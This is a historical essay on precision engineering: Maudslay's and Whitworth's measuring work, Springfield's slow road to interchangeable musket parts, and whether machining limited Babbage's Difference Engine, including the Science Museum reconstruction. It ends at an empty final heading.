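Maudslay brought that precision into heavier engineering. Before him, workmen mostly cut screws by hand with a file, chisel and hammer, and each nut fitted only its own bolt. He tried every known way of making better screws. His most successful machine, from about 1800, pressed a slanting knife into a turning bar of soft metal. The slant carried the knife along the bar and left a spiral groove, which another tool deepened. The knife advances πd tan θ per turn, where d is the bar's diameter and θ is the knife's slant, so a one-inch bar and a slant of 1.8 degrees give ten threads to the inch. Maudslay could adjust the knife until the pitch was right, without copying an existing screw.

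The best of these soft screws became a master for the screw-cutting lathe, which reproduced it in harder metal. Gears connected the turning work to the master screw, and changing the gears changed the pitch of the new screw. Maudslay's lathes of about 1797 and 1800 survive. Ramsden had already linked a screw to a sliding tool. Cantrell and Cookson reject the old claim that Maudslay invented the slide rest, the moving support that holds the tool. Maudslay's lathes were all metal, which made them rigid, and he spent ten years and a great deal of money improving the screws.

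One of his screws, meant for dividing the scales of astronomical instruments at Greenwich, was five feet long with fifty threads to the inch. Its nut was a foot long and gripped 600 threads at once. If the errors of individual threads were random and the nut shared its load evenly among them, the errors would average out to about 1/24 of their usual size, because averaging reduces random errors by the square root of the number of threads. Averaging would not reduce an error that stretched the whole screw evenly.

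Maudslay also put a fine screw into a bench micrometer, which he nicknamed the Lord Chancellor because it settled arguments about size. Nasmyth mentions readings to a thousandth of an inch, while Cantrell and Cookson mention readings to a ten-thousandth. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the micrometer in 1918 and found it extraordinarily accurate for its date, despite small errors caused by springiness in the frame.

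### A millionth of an inch

Most workshops were far less accurate than this. Whitworth set up in Manchester in 1833, after working at Joseph Clement's works, where Charles Babbage's calculating machine was being built. At that time, a good workman was pleased to get a shaft or cylinder right to 1/32 of an inch, barely better than the accuracy of Wilkinson's big cylinder nearly sixty years before. This was about the smallest difference the eye could judge, so Whitworth turned to touch. Even a child can feel a difference of 1/5,000 of an inch between two plugs by trying them in the same hole.

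Whitworth's measuring machine held a steel bar between two flat, parallel faces. A screw with twenty threads to the inch moved one face, and a wheel on the screw had 500 divisions, so each division moved the face by 1/10,000 of an inch. Loosening the wheel by one division was enough to make the bar drop. In a finer version, a worm gear turned the wheel, and the machine responded to a millionth of an inch. Whitworth showed his machine at the Great Exhibition of 1851.

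The machine was sensitive enough to detect a difference of a millionth of an inch between two bars, and no smaller, but measuring a bar's length to that accuracy was much harder. Steel expands by about twelve parts in a million for each degree Celsius, so a one-inch bar grows by a millionth of an inch when it warms by less than a tenth of a degree. Finding a bar's length in inches also requires comparing it with a standard inch. Before 1917, the US National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, could certify gauge blocks only to about 0.75 micrometres (thirty millionths of an inch), according to an estimate in *Length and Dimensional Measurements at NIST* (Swyt, 2001). The bureau reached one millionth in 1935, more than eighty years after Whitworth's demonstration.

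Length has no built-in check like the one a circle provides, where the angles must add up to 360 degrees. The yard was defined by an agreed standard bar, so other yard measures had to be copied from it. After fire ruined Britain's standard in 1834, its replacement was based on older scales that had been compared with it. Richard Sheepshanks spent ten years on this work in a cellar at the Royal Astronomical Society, took some 200,000 readings and died just before finishing it.

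Carl Edward Johansson made such copies much easier to use. He worked at a Swedish rifle factory, where every dimension of a gun needed its own gauge. *Gauge Blocks* (Doiron, 2008) dates his idea of combining blocks to 1896. Very flat steel blocks cling together when someone slides one onto another, which is called wringing, and the length of the stack equals the sum of the blocks' lengths to within a fraction of a micrometre. Blocks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 mm can therefore make every whole millimetre from 1 to 15. According to *Wonders of World Engineering*, the blocks had an error of no more than two parts in a million, or 0.05 micrometres on a 25 mm block.

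### The ladder

| Date | Work or instrument | Micrometres | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770s | Ramsden's dividing engine | 28 | smallest marked step, at the rim |
| 1776 | Wilkinson's 50-inch cylinder | 1,000 | largest error |
| early 1800s | Maudslay's plates | 25 | flatness |
| early 1800s | Maudslay's micrometer | 2.5 | finest reading |
| 1833 | good ordinary shop work | 800 | usual error |
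| 1840 | Whitworth's plates | 0.25 | flatness, if a hundred times Maudslay's |
| 1851 | Whitworth's measuring machine | 0.025 | smallest detectable difference |
| from 1896 | Johansson's blocks | 0.05 | error on a 25 mm block |
| before 1917 | US gauge-block calibration | 0.75 | uncertainty of length |
| 1922 | same | 0.075 | uncertainty of length |
| 1935 | same | 0.025 | uncertainty of length |
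| 2001 | same | 0.008 | uncertainty of length |

The best instruments were decades ahead of ordinary work in precision. Doiron points out that industry did not widely adopt early micrometers because they were slower to use than simple calipers and finer than factories needed. Factories caught up later. According to an analysis Swyt cites, machining tolerances tightened about tenfold every twenty years through the middle of the twentieth century, and normal precision work went from around 10 micrometres in 1920–40 to under 1 micrometre after 1980.

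The three-plate method of making flat surfaces, the closed circle and the slanting knife needed ideas and patience far more than precise tools. Ramsden needed a lathe to turn his wheel and cut his screw, but a mediocre one was good enough. A better designer could probably have developed all of these decades earlier if somebody had been willing to pay for the work.

Whitworth's measuring machine could not work until it had flat faces and a good screw. Johansson's blocks also needed flat faces, along with a reliable way to check lengths. Whitworth had described wringing in 1856, forty years before the blocks, but the problem they solved grew slowly, as factories accumulated fixed gauges and then more gauges to check those for wear. The bureau's 1922 improvement came from measuring blocks with light waves, which depended on physics that toolmakers did not have in Whitworth's day.

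Copying a standard also requires a more accurate standard to copy from. Under a rule of thumb from 1918, a gauge had to be four or five times more accurate than the part it checked, and the gauge's calibration had to be more accurate than the gauge by a similar factor. One more such step meant that the national laboratory had to work about a hundred times more accurately than the factory floor. At the highest accuracies, the machines themselves become the limit. *Recent Developments in Mechanical Ultraprecision Machining for Nano/Micro Device Manufacturing* traces machining to 0.01 micrometres back to diamond cutting between the 1950s and 1970s, and lists tools, machines and controls accurate to nanometres among its prerequisites.

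### Why it still takes time

Even with the three-plate method, accurate plates are hard to make. Holtzapffel warns that if the scraper takes too much off one place, the workman has to lower the rest of the surface to match, and that the risk grows as he nears the end. Planing machines replaced much of the early filing, but the workman still had to do the scraping. A workshop has to make a set of three only once, because copying a finished plate is far easier. Holtzapffel advised keeping one of the set aside and using it only to make or correct others, since plates in daily use wear, especially in the middle.

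Surface plates also bend. A plate on four feet twists on an uneven bench, which is why Whitworth preferred three supports. Heat is harder to manage. Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* describes a pair of iron plates 15.2 cm long and 3.5 cm thick. If the top of a solid plate that size is one degree Celsius warmer than the underside, the plate domes by about 0.9 micrometres, more than three times the error in the table for Whitworth's plates. The only way to prevent this error is to wait for the plate's temperature to even out or to control the temperature of the room.

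The slowest source of error is the metal itself, which changes shape or size over time. Iron castings keep internal stresses after they cool and change shape as these relax, so makers season castings before finishing them. Hardened steel changes length too, and NIST spent about a decade in the 1950s developing heat treatments that made gauge blocks stable. A metre bar made of Invar at the National Physical Laboratory grew slowly but steadily for thirty years, although this nickel steel hardly expands with heat and had looked ideal for standards of length.

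Testing whether a new material keeps its length takes years because the changes are so small. Doiron's laboratory could repeat its measurements of a 50 mm block to about 20 nanometres. A block that size growing by one part in a million each year gains only 50 nanometres a year, which is hard to tell from measurement error. A newer machine can repeat its measurements of a metre-long bar to 50 nanometres. At the same rate, the bar would grow 1,000 nanometres a year, and Doiron estimates that the machine could measure stability to one part in a million in a few months.

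## Making gun parts that fit any gun

Musket parts needed less accuracy than Whitworth's plates. Financial History (2023) puts the requirement at about a hundredth of an inch, and Ramsden's dividing engine already worked in steps nine times finer in the 1770s. But the US government's armoury at Springfield, Massachusetts, could not make interchangeable gun parts in quantity until 64 years after an impressive demonstration of them in 1785.

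Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister to France, wrote to John Jay about a demonstration by a gunmaker named Honoré Blanc. Blanc showed him the parts of fifty musket locks (the firing mechanisms), sorted into compartments. Jefferson picked out parts at random, put several locks together himself and found that the parts fitted "in the most perfect manner". Blanc had finished only the lock. He expected to make a whole musket for two livres less than the usual price, though not in any quantity for two or three years.

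*Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (Malone, Raber and colleagues, 1989), a history of the Springfield Armory, notes that the description of Blanc's system mentions no power-driven machinery. Skilled men could apparently make the parts with files and guides. But neither the French nor the American war department adopted the system at first, and France later dropped it so completely that by 1850 its military had never heard of it, according to Lienhard. In America, French officers who had joined the US Army kept arguing for it.

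### The Whitney legend

American schoolbooks long credited interchangeable gun parts to Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin, who took a federal contract for muskets in 1798. Malone and colleagues say no primary source supports the usual story that he amazed the Secretary of War by assembling ten locks from a pile of mixed parts. According to the Linda Hall Library, the larger legend began with Whitney's own claims in the 1820s, which his first biographer repeated. Historians accepted it until Robert Woodbury examined the evidence in 1960.

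Surviving guns contradict the legend that Whitney made interchangeable parts, since the lock parts of his guns in one collection do not interchange. His armoury did almost no machine work on lock parts before 1825, the year he died, and the famous "Whitney milling machine" arrived there some years later. When Callender Irvine, a federal purchasing official, demanded more uniform muskets during the War of 1812, Whitney sneered at the expense.

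Whitney understood that America had too few gunsmiths, so he planned to have inexperienced men each make one part, using water-powered machines and files with guides. He then had to ask repeatedly for more time. The historian Merritt Roe Smith, interviewed in BackStory's *Fake It Until You Make It*, says Whitney promoted interchangeable parts but never achieved them.

Simeon North, a Connecticut gunmaker, has a slightly better claim. In 1813 he signed a contract with Irvine for pistols with interchangeable parts. But the only evidence of his success is a remark that he fitted every part to the same lock, which doesn't show how well parts from different pistols worked together.

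### Five locks taken apart

In a musket lock, the mainspring turns a pivoting piece called the tumbler, which drives the flint forward to strike sparks into a pan of powder. A small lever called the sear holds the tumbler back until the soldier pulls the trigger. These parts rub and catch on one another, so small errors in their size or shape matter.

Benjamin Prescott, Springfield's superintendent, said in 1815 that making lock parts good enough to fit any lock was a "ridiculous idea". He wrote that "it cannot be done" until somebody found a material for tools "that will not wear by constant use". He had a point, because if a guide or cutter loses a little metal with every part, the thousandth part will not match the first.

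In 1828 Captain R. L. Baker and the master armourer Benjamin Moor inspected a hundred Springfield muskets from 1819 and 1820 at the Pittsburgh Arsenal, measuring about 280 dimensions on each lock. Ninety-nine of the locks worked, but the pull needed to fire them ranged from 7 to 27 pounds. Across 21 dimensions of the tumbler, the largest and smallest examples differed by an average of 0.03 inch. They also made a hardwood mould of one lockplate, the plate that carries the other parts, and only ten of the other lockplates fitted it.

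Nobody knows what instruments Moor used, but his figures look sound. Robert Gordon, who co-wrote the Springfield history, measured five of the same dimensions on later tumblers for that model, and all fell within Moor's ranges.

Baker and Moor then took five locks apart and tried each part in the other four locks, making 20 exchanges for each kind of part.

| Part | Exchanges that worked, out of 20 | Average tries to find a fit |
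|---|---|---|
| Pan | 0 | none fitted |
| Hammer | 3 | 6.7 |
| Tumbler | 10 | 2.0 |
| Bridle | 6 | 3.3 |
| Sear | 14 | 1.4 |
| Mainspring | 14 | 1.4 |
| Sear spring | 4 | 5.0 |

Multiplying the last six success rates gives the chance that a random set of those parts would fit: 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.0022, or about 0.2%. If the pan is also random, the chance on these figures is zero. The multiplication assumes that each part's fit is independent of the others. One badly drilled lockplate would probably have caused several exchanges to fail together, which would make the true chance somewhat higher. But each exchange put one strange part among neighbours that a workman had already filed to suit one another, so a lock made entirely of strange parts might have been less likely to fit.

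The same arithmetic shows why Blanc's idea was much easier to understand than to carry out. If each of the seven parts had fitted 90% of the time, fewer than half of the randomly assembled locks would have worked. For nine locks out of ten to work, each part must fit about 98.5% of the time.

### Gauges without rulers

After 1815 the Ordnance Department, which supplied the army's weapons, made uniformity its policy. Some officers hoped soldiers could use spare parts to repair guns in the field. Armoury managers had a more immediate problem because many muskets were badly made and inspectors had only their own judgment to decide which to reject.

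At that time an armoury specified a musket by keeping a pattern, one approved gun that the others had to match. Comparing parts by eye left a lot of room for error, and gauges made the comparison much finer. Some gauges were slots or holes for the part to enter, and others were moulds cut to its outline. Inspectors checked the bore of a barrel with two plugs, one that had to fit inside and one that had to be too large to fit. A workman can feel a difference of about a thousandth of an inch between a part and a gauge, which is a thirtieth of the variation Moor found in the tumblers. Workmen also used filing jigs, which held a part between hardened steel plates and showed where to stop filing.

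Gauges were slow to make because a toolmaker filed each one by hand, repeatedly trying it against the pattern, and had to start again if he took off too much metal. In 1821 the department asked Roswell Lee, who had run Springfield since 1815, for thirty pattern muskets and a set of inspection gauges. A year later he had not finished the gauges. Inspectors of contract muskets seem to have had eleven gauges in 1823. Springfield owned 382 gauges of all kinds by 1834 and 754 by 1842, enough for every man who brought parts to size.

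In 1834 the armoury had only one straight edge and no graduated rulers. Its toolmakers copied everything from a pattern gun. This worked because interchangeable parts only have to be made the same size each time, so nobody needed to know their sizes in inches. The lack of accurate length standards was therefore not what limited the armoury's production of interchangeable parts.

Springfield may have wasted some time by reinventing French methods. The French already had gauges for their musket of 1777, and Springfield's later gauges closely resembled them. But Lee's men seem to have had no French examples in 1821. The department sent Lieutenant Daniel Tyler to France in late 1829 to study arms-making, and by 1835 Springfield had a full system of gauges. Malone and colleagues think the timing suggests that Tyler's trip may have influenced the system, though no document confirms this.

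Prescott was right that the tools would wear. The National Park Service's *Making Guns* notes that parts became less alike as the steel guides wore away. Springfield never found a material that didn't wear, so it had to keep replacing the plates in its filing jigs.

### Machines for wood, files for iron

Springfield's most impressive early machines made wooden gunstocks. In 1819 Thomas Blanchard, a Massachusetts mechanic, patented a lathe that could carve a stock's irregular shape. A wheel followed the surface of a slowly turning model, and a spinning cutter copied the wheel's movements on a turning block of walnut. Blanchard worked at Springfield from 1823 and built 14 machines, some for shaping the stock and others for cutting recesses for the metal parts.

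Blanchard's machines did about half of the work, and men with hand tools did the rest. Under his contract, the labour for each stock cost 82 to 87 cents, down from more than a dollar. Cyrus Buckland, the armoury's chief machinist, later replaced the machines with sturdier ones that did more of the job. By 1854 a stock took less than an hour and a half to make, compared with a day and a half before Blanchard. Hand work still took two-thirds of that time.

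Machining iron was much harder. Milling cuts metal with a rotating toothed cutter, and the machine has to be stiff enough to resist the force of the cut. Springfield's early machines had wooden frames that were too flexible for heavy work. Their cutters had fine, file-like teeth that left little room for chips, and the uneven quality of wrought iron also caused trouble. North's factory had a machine that could mill flat surfaces by about 1818, but Springfield got one only around 1834. By 1842 Springfield had some iron-framed machines and equipment for making cutters with larger teeth, which could remove more metal at each pass. Without these improvements, an ingenious milling machine design would have been of limited use.

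Surviving gun locks suggest that skilled filing was at least as important as machinery in making parts interchangeable, although *Making Guns* says that machinery made interchangeability practical. Gordon studied the tool marks on ten locks and found that the use of machines to finish parts changed little between 1830 and 1852, while the filing steadily improved. Variation in the locks' dimensions fell from about 3% in the early years to less than 0.3% by the 1880s.

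Milling saved the filers much heavy work. In 1852, twenty-six men ran fifty-seven milling machines that cut lock parts roughly to shape, and twenty-four filers then brought the parts to gauge. But filing still took about half the labour of making a tumbler in 1864, and filers earned the best wages. Springfield had started with too few skilled men and took two generations to build a workforce that could file this accurately. France already had experienced gunmakers in 1785, so this part of the delay was probably specific to America.

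### Hardening the finished parts

Workmen had to file the parts while the metal was soft, but soft parts wear out quickly in a lock. So after filing, they case-hardened the iron parts, which gave them a hard skin of steel, and heated, quenched and tempered the steel ones. This treatment slightly changed the parts' dimensions, and many people thought these changes alone would make useful interchangeability impossible.

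The traditional method largely avoided the problem. A workman filed one set of parts until they worked together, stamped them with matching numbers, hardened them and reassembled the same set. A factory that mixes its parts has to make them uniform enough to fit after hardening. In about 1848, Springfield's assemblers took lock parts from bins and filed them a little so that each lock ran smoothly. By 1849 the parts were alike enough for the armoury to harden them before assembly. Malone and colleagues count this as practical interchangeability, although the assemblers may still have made some final adjustments.

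Better heating equipment doesn't seem to explain the success. In 1864 Springfield still had day labourers do the hardening, without instruments to control the temperature.

### Hall's rifles

John Hall reached a similar goal much earlier, on a smaller scale. In 1819 he signed a contract to make 1,000 rifles of his own design at Harpers Ferry in Virginia, the site of the other federal armoury. The rifles loaded at the breech, the rear end of the barrel. Hall spent several years building heavy, iron-framed machines and used 63 gauges. The Ordnance Department recognised his rifles as interchangeable in 1827. By 1834 North was making rifles in Connecticut whose parts fitted Hall's, using gauges he had designed himself.

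The evidence for Hall's interchangeable parts is better than the evidence for Whitney's, but it has gaps. A committee that tested Hall's rifles reported that the stocks were interchangeable but only implied that the metal parts were too. In 1987 Gordon and a Springfield curator found that a breech block made at Harpers Ferry in 1838 was interchangeable with one that North had made in 1832.

Hall's machines also did less than some admirers claimed. According to the National Park Service, an Ordnance Department officer wrote in 1832 that machinery did almost everything at Hall's works. But on all the Hall rifles in Springfield's museum, workers finished the breech surfaces that needed a close fit by hand with files.

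Still, Hall was 22 years ahead of Springfield, which suggests that a determined designer could have made interchangeable guns much sooner, at least in small numbers and for a customer who didn't insist on a low price.

### Who paid for it

The committee found that men with files needed only a third more time than Hall's machines to do the same work. That saving may not have covered the cost of the machines. Until the Civil War, interchangeable arms in America were no cheaper than the guns the government could buy from contractors, despite Blanc's promise of a cheaper musket. Springfield needed about six man-days to make a musket in 1810 and 5.4 in 1825, after a decade of new machinery.

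Private firms found the standard expensive to meet. Robbins & Lawrence, a Vermont company that made government rifles in the 1840s, expected to lose about 38% to bad materials and workmanship. In a memoir quoted in Alexander's *Tool of the Month*, one of the founders credited the California gold rush with saving the firm from financial disaster. Guns were in such demand that the firm could sell its second-quality work, mixed with good parts, at the full government price.

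The work therefore depended on a government willing to pay for uniformity for decades. Gauges were a large investment that made sense only for a long run of nearly identical guns. Easy repair, the advantage Jefferson had noticed first, hardly materialised, because arsenals and armouries still did most repairs until after the First World War. The government did, however, get a fairer and stricter way to control quality.

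Ford (2005), in *The Springfield Armory's role in developing interchangeable parts*, also credits Lee with sharing designs and equipment freely, so gunmakers could learn from one another without patents getting in the way. An exception was Blanchard, who collected a royalty of nine cents on every stock. Other countries could then buy what the American gunmakers had developed. Smithurst (2020), in *The Development, Technology and Application of Mechanised Manufacture*, describes how the British factory at Enfield began making rifles with interchangeable parts in 1857, largely with American technology.

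### Choosing parts that fit

Selective assembly was often cheaper. The assembler tries parts from a pile until he finds one that fits, so the factory needs neither perfectly uniform parts nor much filing. If a part fits with probability p, he needs 1/p tries on average. Leaving out the pan, the last column of the table adds up to about 20 tries for a complete set of parts for the locks of 1819 and 1820. If the same parts had been assembled at random, about one set in 450 would have fit.

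Sorting parts by size makes the method more systematic. Suppose that pins and holes each vary by 0.010 inch. If workers pair them at random, the gap between pin and hole can vary by 0.020 inch. If they sort both into five size groups, each spanning 0.002 inch, and pair each group of pins with the corresponding group of holes, smallest with smallest, the gap varies by only 0.004 inch, with no improvement in the machines. But the factory may end up with too many pins in one group and too few in another, and a spare part has to come from the right group.

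Watchmakers used selective assembly, and so did Winchester and Remington when they made Enfield rifles for Britain during the First World War. The US Army insisted on standardised parts instead for its own version of the rifle. One man could then assemble more than five times as many rifles. The price fell to about $26, from the $30 that Britain had ended up paying, although British orders had already covered most of the cost of the equipment. Critics complained that setting up the new system delayed production when the army badly needed rifles.

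Frederick Colvin, an American manufacturing expert, thought it was seldom economical to make every part interchangeable, especially parts that wear. He praised Henry Ford for making only whole subassemblies interchangeable in the Liberty aircraft engine.

### Good rifles from rejected parts

Springfield continued some hand filing until perhaps 1931. In the summer of 1943, its staff took apart ten new M1 rifles, the army's standard infantry weapon, mixed the parts and reassembled the rifles without selecting or filing any parts. All ten worked. When they repeated the test with Winchester rifles, two of the ten needed slight bending or smoothing.

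Yet many of Springfield's parts were officially defective. More than half of some critical components fell outside the tolerances on the drawings, while 98% passed the final test of whether they worked. The tolerances were evidently tighter than the rifle needed. Colvin remembered a wartime chief inspector who kept a rifle that shot well even though it was built entirely from parts that inspectors had rejected.

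The Springfield armoury could make parts alike long before it knew how much they could safely differ. As late as 1917, most of its gauges had no stated limits, and inspectors relied on experience. In 1924 the armoury began designing gauges for an army pistol from the official drawings. After nearly seven years' work, it found that the parts Colt was making did not fit the gauges at all. The pistols worked well, so the armoury remade the gauges.

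A better designer could have helped by working out which dimensions mattered and allowing more variation in the others. John Garand designed the M1 rifle alongside the process for making it, so that machines could do nearly all the work. Malone and colleagues suspect that many of the gauges for Springfield's 1842 musket were also stricter than necessary, but nobody has tested this. Finding out at the time would have required deliberately making parts of slightly different sizes, fitting them into guns and firing the guns.

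## Whether poor machining stopped Babbage's Difference Engine

The English mathematician Charles Babbage spent more than ten years and a great deal of public money on a machine to calculate and print mathematical tables, but never finished it. Imprecise machining probably didn't stop him, although histories of computing usually blame it. The Science Museum in London built one of his engines with parts no more precise than his engineer could make, and it worked. It is less clear whether anyone in the 1840s could have made thousands of such parts at a price somebody would pay.

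### Making a table by addition

Navigators, astronomers, engineers and insurers all depended on printed tables. People worked out the numbers by hand, copied them and set them in type, and each stage added mistakes. Doron Swade, the curator who led the museum's project, reports in *Redeeming Charles Babbage's Mechanical Computer* that a writer in 1834 found 3,700 acknowledged errors in a random selection of 40 volumes. Babbage wanted a machine that would do the arithmetic and press the results into a printing plate, so nobody had to copy them.

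His engines used the method of finite differences, which produces a table by addition alone. The cubes show how it works.

| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 37 | 24 | |
| 4 | 64 | 61 | | |
| 5 | 125 | | | |

Each first difference is the gap between one cube and the next, each second difference is the gap between two consecutive first differences, and so on. The third difference is always 6. Adding 6 to 24 gives 30, adding 30 to 61 gives 91, and adding 91 to 125 gives the next cube, 216, which is 6³. Any polynomial whose highest power is n has a constant nth difference, so a machine with seven columns of differences can tabulate polynomials with powers up to x⁷. Polynomials can approximate logarithms and many other functions.

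Every value depends on the ones before it, so mistakes grow. If the constant seventh difference is one unit too large, the result after n turns is wrong by n(n−1)(n−2)…(n−6)/5,040, which is about 16 billion units after 100 turns. A slip is therefore disastrous but easy to detect, because if the last value in a table is right, the earlier ones almost certainly are too.

### Carrying the tens

Babbage designed Difference Engine No. 2, the one the museum built, between 1847 and 1849. It holds each number on a column of 31 toothed wheels, one for each digit, with the units at the bottom. Seven columns hold the differences and an eighth holds the result. To add one column to the next, the engine turns all the wheels in the first column back to zero at once. Each wheel turns the matching wheel in the next column by the same number of teeth, through an intermediate wheel that then restores the first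 column's number.

Carrying is harder because when a wheel passes 9, the wheel above it must move on by one, and adding 1 to a number that is all nines moves every wheel in the column. In earlier calculators, the force from turning the lowest wheel had to move all the others. Swade explained in a 1999 talk, *Babbage Difference Engine #2*, that this limited those machines to six or eight digits, or perhaps twelve.

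Babbage separated the carrying from the adding. During the addition, a wheel that passes 9 only nudges a lever into a "warned" position. A shaft then turns, and arms arranged in a spiral around it reach the levers one at a time from the bottom up. Each arm misses an unwarned lever but pushes a warned one, which moves the wheel above on by one tooth. If that wheel was at 9, it warns the next lever just before the next arm arrives. A carry can therefore run all the way up the column without the shaft moving more than one wheel at a time.

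The wheels have a generous margin for error. According to *Calculation*, a chapter of Swade's technical description of the engine, each has 40 teeth spaced 9 degrees apart. Between operations, a long wedge drops into the gaps between the teeth and pushes any wheel that is slightly out of place back into position, so small errors don't add up. A wheel has to be about 2.25 degrees out before it blocks the wedge and jams the engine. That is about 2 mm at the rim of a wheel 105 mm across, the size given in Science Museum Group's *Babbage's Difference Engine No 2, 2002*.

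The carry levers have much less room for error. Each one has to stop in the right notch when a wheel nudges it, and again when an arm pushes it. A lever that has not been nudged has to hold its wheel still. One shaft carries all thirty arms in a column, so a builder can't change its timing to suit one bad lever without disturbing the timing of the other twenty-nine. The engine has 210 levers, and all of them have to work correctly for each result, so a table of 100 values takes 21,000 lever actions. If failures are independent, each action can fail only about once in 200,000 times for nine out of ten such tables to be free of faults. The levers therefore have to match one another closely.

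### How the first engine failed

Babbage never tried to build Difference Engine No. 2. He had failed to complete the earlier and much larger No. 1, which needed about 25,000 parts. The government gave him £1,500 to start it in 1823, and he hired Joseph Clement, a London engineer who had worked for Henry Maudslay.

Progress was slow from the start. According to Roberts's *History of Babbage's First Difference Engine*, Clement spent much of his time on drawings and on making the tools for the job, including a large lathe and a planing machine. Babbage also kept enlarging the design, from 12-digit results and five differences to 16 digits and seven differences in 1830, and later to 18 digits. Work stopped for about a year from May 1829 because Clement had not been paid.

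The Treasury paid only after the work was done, and from 1831 its auditors delayed each payment by another two or three months. Babbage covered the gap with advances to Clement of as much as £1,000. The government put up a fireproof building for the engine next to Babbage's house, four miles from Clement's workshop, and Clement wanted about £600 a year in extra expenses to work there. In March 1833 Babbage refused to advance him any more money until he withdrew the claim. Clement dismissed his men, and work never resumed. Neither man seems to have mentioned precision in the quarrel.

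Clement had made about 12,000 parts by then. Swade (2004), in *Babbage, Charles*, says that these were almost all the parts for calculating, though most were unassembled, and that Clement had not made the parts for printing. The calculating half was therefore closer to completion than the usual claim that half the parts were made suggests. Clement's draughtsman, Charles Jarvis, warned that the printing half was more difficult.

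The government's total bill is usually given as £17,470. According to Roberts, £2,190 went on the buildings and £15,288 on the engine itself. The steam locomotive John Bull cost £784 in 1831, so the unfinished engine cost as much as nineteen locomotives. In 1842 the Treasury thought another £8,000 would finish it, while Babbage expected to need £14,000 to £17,000. After George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, advised that the engine was useless, the government gave up the project. Babbage had also told ministers that he had invented a better machine, which probably didn't make them more willing to pay for the old one.

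Roberts suggests that another workshop could not easily have taken over. Each workshop used its own rulers and tools, so new parts might not have fitted Clement's. Copying from a pattern, as the Springfield armoury did, works badly when a job moves between shops that don't share one. Roberts admits that the point needs more research. But Wright, a former employee of Clement's, offered to do the work for less and said his tools were close enough to Clement's.

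### Building the engine to find out

In 1985 Allan Bromley, an Australian computer scientist who had spent years studying Babbage's papers, proposed that the Science Museum build Difference Engine No. 2 in time for Babbage's 200th birthday in December 1991. No. 2 was the obvious choice because its drawings had survived complete and it needed only a third as many parts as No. 1. Half of its 8,000 parts were for calculating and half for printing, and the museum left the printer until later to save time and money.

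The builders first needed to know how precise they could fairly be. Bromley and a museum colleague measured surviving parts of No. 1 and found that Clement could repeat a part to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch (about 0.04 to 0.05 mm). Babbage's drawings gave no tolerances, materials or methods of manufacture, so the team had to prepare about fifty new drawings. They analysed the metal in old parts to choose a suitable bronze. They used computer-controlled machines and welded some pieces that Babbage would have forged, but Swade (1996), in *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2*, says they made sure no part was more precise than workshops of Babbage's time could have made it. The only material Babbage lacked was a grade of spring steel, which affected only the engine's speed.

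Babbage's drawings also contained mistakes. The wheels turned the wrong way for the carry mechanism, so the engine could not have worked as drawn. Bromley fixed this by making alternate columns mirror images. Tim Robinson, who built his own model of the engine, argues that Babbage had already assumed mirrored columns in his timing diagram, in which case only the layout was wrong. Babbage also provided no way to stop the wheels from slipping while an operator set the starting numbers, so the builders added locks.

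The most worrying correction was to the drive. Outside engineers doubted that anyone could turn the handle, so the team reluctantly added a gear that made it four times easier to turn. Swade later said the engine could not have run without the gear, because one of the cams that moved the wedges was too steep. The builders made their additions removable and used only devices available to Babbage. He would presumably have found the same faults once he started assembling the machine.

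According to Swade's *The building of a time machine* (2000), even a small test piece that added two-digit numbers took four years instead of the planned one, partly because of upheavals at the museum. Assembly of the full calculating section began in November 1990 and finished the following May, but the engine kept jamming. The engineers could not disconnect the drive from the calculating columns to isolate a fault, so they went along the machine with a screwdriver, looking for the place where the parts no longer had any play.

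On 29 November 1991 the engine completed its first full calculation, a table of the first 100 seventh powers. The calculation used all seven differences but did not fully test 31-digit carrying, because the largest result, 100⁷, has only 15 digits. In 1993 Swade reported that the engine had worked without error since then. The calculating section cost just under £300,000. The museum added the printer in 2002.

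Swade had expected parts from computer-controlled machines to be interchangeable, but they were not. The engineers had to adjust parts by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch, especially in the carry mechanism. *Build*, the assembly chapter of the technical description, gives a procedure for testing every lever against every nib on its wheel and bending the lever with a special tool if it stopped short of its notch or overshot it. If the timing was wrong, a steel arm could snap a bronze lever. Some faults appeared only at full size. The arms that turned the wheels had engaged smoothly in the test piece but jammed repeatedly in the full columns until the engineers bevelled their edges.

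All this adjustment supports Babbage's demand for high precision, which some historians had attributed to perfectionism. It also suggests that modern machines did not give the museum a decisive advantage in accuracy, since Clement's workshop could also do skilled fitting.

### Precise enough, but at what price?

The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes, on good evidence, that precision was not what limited Babbage. The evidence includes the museum's engine and a section of No. 1, with about 2,000 parts, that Clement assembled in 1832 and that still works. Two small doubts remain. Most of Clement's parts were scrapped, so the ones that were measured may be better than average. Modern machines with a permitted error of two thousandths of an inch may also usually do better than that, so the museum's parts may have been more alike than Clement's.

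The reconstruction is much weaker evidence about cost. The museum used 46 specialist firms, which made 4,000 parts in six months. They could share the work because they all used the same standard measures. Clement had about ten employees and took nearly ten years, including the stoppage, to make his 12,000 parts. At his rate, the 8,000 parts of Difference Engine No. 2 would have taken almost seven years.

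The engineering bill for No. 1 came to about £1.27 per part, including the drawings and tools. At that price, No. 2 would have cost roughly £10,000. It might have cost less, because No. 2 repeated many of its parts and Clement had already built the special tools, although he was entitled to keep them. It might also have cost more, because Clement assembled only about a seventh of No. 1 and never had to find the faults in a complete engine.

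Collier and MacLachlan, in *Charles Babbage And the Engines of Perfection*, say that the work required more time and money than Babbage had. The claim about money seems doubtful, since he inherited about £100,000 in 1827, and Swade thinks he could have paid for the engines himself. A private fortune could probably have paid for one engine, but that would not have made the engine a sensible purchase for anyone else, and experts disagreed about whether machine-made tables were worth the expense.

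Babbage himself later looked for a cheaper way to make parts. From 1834 he worked on the Analytical Engine, a far more ambitious machine designed to follow a program on punched cards. In the late 1860s he was trying to make parts for it by pressure die-casting, which forces molten metal into a reusable mould. According to Swade, this was about twenty years before anyone else is known to have used the process. The cost of making nearly identical parts may well have been the main obstacle to the Analytical Engine, since Clement had already shown that such parts could be made, though they were expensive.

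### A rougher engine

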